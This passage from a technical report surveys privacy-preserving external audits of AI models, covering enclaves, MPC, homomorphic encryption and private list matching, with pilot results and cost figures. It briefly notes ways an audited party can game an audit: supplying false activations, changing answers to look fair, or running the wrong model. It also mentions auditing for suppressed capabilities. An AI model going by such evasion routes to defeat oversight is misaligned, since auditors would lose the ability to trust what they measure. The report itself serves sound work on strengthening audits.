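The auditor also had to trust Google in other ways. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system's build. Google took little risk, since its weights never left its own cloud. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on such a test, but weaker evidence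 that the test would be safe for an auditor who distrusts the developer.

OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

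Enclaves can also handle much larger models and give access to activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. On eight H200 processors, confidential mode made runs that recorded activations about 33 per cent slower. The recording tool itself caused a larger slowdown, because it disables a shortcut for sending instructions to the processor. In one set of timings without confidential mode, it increased the time for a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds.

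### Studying data without receiving a copy

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, let OpenMined examine a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure, then wrote a program to find documents about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones, and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI read the program, ran it on the real data and checked the results before releasing a summary.

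| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

This review process was the only protection. EleutherAI could read the search program, and the evaluator had to trust that the program ran on the promised data. An evaluator who cannot see the documents also has trouble noticing what a search missed. EleutherAI could measure what was missed only because it knew which documents were relevant, so an auditor should first test its search on data it can read.

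The US Census Bureau's xD team used cryptography in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* to check whether a model works equally well for different demographic groups when the model's owner does not hold the demographic data. The demonstration uses Private Join and Compute, an open-source Google protocol that finds the people who appear on both of two private lists and adds up a number attached to each.

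Suppose a developer has a list of people and knows for which of them its model was wrong, while an agency has a list of people in one ethnic group. Each person's identifier is turned into a number, which one side and then the other raises to its own secret power in modular arithmetic. The result is the same whichever side goes first. For example, with a modulus of 23 and secret powers of 3 and 5, raising 2 to the power 3 gives 8, and raising 8 to the power 5 gives 16. Applying the 5 first gives 9 and then 16. A person on both lists therefore ends up with the same disguised number on each, and neither side can undo the other's step.

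The developer attaches an encrypted 1 to each person for whom the model was wrong and an encrypted 0 to everyone else. The agency adds up the ciphertexts for the matching people, and the developer decrypts only the total. If 400 people match and the total is 60, the model's error rate for that group is 15 per cent. The model never runs under encryption, so the audit takes little computation.

Lazovich (2024), in *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection*, applied the protocol to a public dataset of race and ethnicity. Walton, also of the Census Bureau, lists the protocol's disadvantages as the computation it requires and privacy attacks. For example, the developer could submit a list with a single name, and the number of matches, 0 or 1, would show whether that person belongs to the group. The two sides could prevent this by refusing to release results for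 small lists.

Oasis Labs built a similar system with Meta. According to Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI*, the system uses MPC, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs to compare a model's predictions with sensitive demographic data. Here too, the cryptography is applied to the predictions, not the model.

### Models that ran under MPC

TRUCE, the benchmarking platform from Microsoft Research, is the most complete test of a language model under MPC. Rajore and colleagues used the Sigma protocol for the MPC tests. The times in the table are their averages over ten samples, multiplied by the number of questions in each test.

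| Model and task | Questions | Time in an enclave | Time under MPC | Traffic under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, film reviews | 1,821 | 3 seconds | 40 minutes | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, Hindi sentence pairs | 5,010 | 42 seconds | 17 hours | 76 TB |
| Llama2-7B, last word of a passage | 5,153 | 4.6 minutes | 18 hours | 199 TB |

The traffic figures clearly leave out the dealer's keys. If these keys were the size published for Sigma, the Llama test would need about 1.3 petabytes of them. The models and test sets were all public, one team ran both sides, and the protocol is semi-honest. TRUCE shows that a test of several thousand questions is feasible for a seven-billion-parameter model, but no developer has yet used MPC to protect the weights of a commercial language model in a published audit.

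Rajore and colleagues also consider the risk to the developer that a secret test may be a bad one. They suggest that the auditor commit to every question, and that a third party then pick 100 at random and inspect them. If 5 per cent of the questions are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. The auditor must then prove that it used the same questions in the real test. This is easy in an enclave, because the program can check the questions against the commitments.

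Fairness audits have used MPC on smaller models. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a library that keeps both a company's classifier and the investigator's sensitive data hidden. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses providers that change their answers to look fair. Earlier methods could detect this if the auditor had background knowledge that the provider did not know about. Hiding the auditor's queries cryptographically reduces the need for that knowledge.

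### Whether enclaves are enough

In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) expect enclaves to come first, followed by designs that add cryptography to reduce the need to trust the hardware. They see fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term endpoint because it requires neither trust in a chip nor an exchange of messages during the computation. Two of them work at the company Prem AI.

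Encrypted computation is getting faster, as the encrypted versions of BERT show. But a slowdown of 10,000 times would have to halve more than 13 times to disappear. An audit could probably tolerate a slowdown of 100 times, which would take between six and seven halvings. Models are also growing, so encryption may become practical for today's models long before it does for the newest ones. Andreoletti and colleagues also define privacy as only the client being able to read the prompt and the answer, which covers only the auditor's secrets.

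Supporters of enclaves say that they are fast, keep the architecture hidden and provide attestation. Irregular, a security company, notes that a RAND report co-written by its chief executive strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection against nation-states. A developer that already relies on enclaves to protect its weights from thieves has less reason to refuse them in an audit.

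The main objection to enclaves is that one mistake can defeat the whole system. The security firm Trail of Bits examined an enclave system for WhatsApp before its launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy model, all of which Meta fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also notes vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications, but recognises the technology as a significant extra layer of defence.

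That seems right for most commercial audits. A developer and an auditor in the same country, with a contract that a court can enforce, can treat the enclave as one safeguard among several, but rival governments may still need cryptography.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors need access to a model's internals to uncover latent risks. They consider homomorphic encryption far from ready for large language models and enclaves the most promising option. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that questioning a model cannot reliably reveal suppressed capabilities or hazardous knowledge that was poorly removed. It proposes an enclave with an interface that releases selected internal signals and limits how much data can leave. According to the paper, the hardware is ready, but developers still have to build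 and test the interface. Pour Demain's trial covers part of this work by showing that recording activations in an enclave works at full scale.

No technical method can make a developer take part in an audit. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's projects so far, the owner of the model or data could reject any question. They suggest legislation for research that owners would rather decline.

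### Which method suits which audit

| Audit task | Most practical method in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test, up to about 13 billion parameters | MPC with a dealer | Both sides must accept the dealer and follow the protocol |
| Multiple-choice test, larger model | Enclave, or encrypted inputs for a short test | Trust in the chip, or in the developer to run the right model |
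| Secret probe on a few activations | Developer runs the model, encryption protects the probe | Developer sees the prompts and could supply false activations |
| Overlap between secret datasets | Private matching of the two lists | Finds only exact matches, and either side can omit entries |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Enclave, or supervised work at the developer's offices | Hard to limit in advance what the auditor may take away |
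| Fine-tuning | Enclave, with joint training only for small models | Trust in the chip |

An overlap check can show whether test questions have leaked into training data. The two sides can use the same matching method as Private Join and Compute, with pieces of text in place of people. It is better to compare every run of, say, 13 words than whole questions, because one changed comma would hide a whole-question match. A fine-tuning dataset of 100 million words has about 100 million such runs. If a processor core disguises 20,000 runs per second, that takes about 83 minutes, and at 32 bytes each the disguised runs fill 3.2 GB. For ten trillion words of pre-training data, they would fill 320 terabytes and take one core 16 years, which is possible for a large developer with thousands of cores.

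Red-teaming is poorly suited to MPC and homomorphic encryption because each question depends on the last answer and the answers are often long. It may also benefit from less secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after an early audit by the group now called METR, that it felt it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They reply that auditors could get much of this benefit from better access and information, and would stay more independent. A practical compromise is for auditors to explore openly with the developer's help, then confirm the findings with questions hidden from the developer.

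### Encrypting only the sensitive part

Encrypting only part of an audit can save a lot of computation, for example when the auditor wants to keep its probe secret. The developer runs the model on ordinary prompts, unencrypted and at full speed, and keeps the activation vector $h$. The auditor sends the developer its encrypted probe $p$. The developer multiplies it by $h$, adds up the products, masks everything except the score, and returns the masked result for the auditor to decrypt. The encrypted computation takes one product and a few rotations, with no bootstrapping, whatever the size of the model.

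If the auditor needs only an average score over $n$ activations, the developer can average the activations first, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p\cdot h_i \;=\; p\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big).$$

Averaging the activations means that half a million of them need only one encrypted product. It also protects the individual vectors from an auditor with many probes. Averaging works only for linear probes, and the whole design works only if the prompts are not secret.

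An audit can also use encryption only for the grading. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (yp-edu, 2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in the field, suggests computing a model's accuracy on encrypted answers and having both sides decrypt the result together, so that nobody learns which questions the model got wrong. For 1,000 questions with four options each, the answers and the answer key are each a list of 4,000 zeros and ones. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the number of correct answers, and each list fits in one CKKS ciphertext.

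Other designs run the secret part of the model's computation in an enclave and the rest on an ordinary processor, which receives only disguised data. Yaluhin compared these with pure cryptography, pure enclaves and other approaches, and found that no type of approach met more than two of three criteria: speed, usefulness of the output and fit with the threat. The disguise needs particular care because researchers have easily reversed the shuffling of activations.

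An enclave and MPC can also protect the same secret together. The developer and the auditor could each run their side of a semi-honest MPC protocol inside an enclave. Attestation would show that both machines were running the agreed program, which makes cheating harder without the extra computation of a maliciously secure protocol. An auditor that broke into its own chip would find only its shares of the weights. It could then start to cheat, but it would still have to find a weakness in the protocol to recover the weights. This setup would still have the full overhead of MPC, so for now it suits a short test of a small model whose weights are unusually sensitive.
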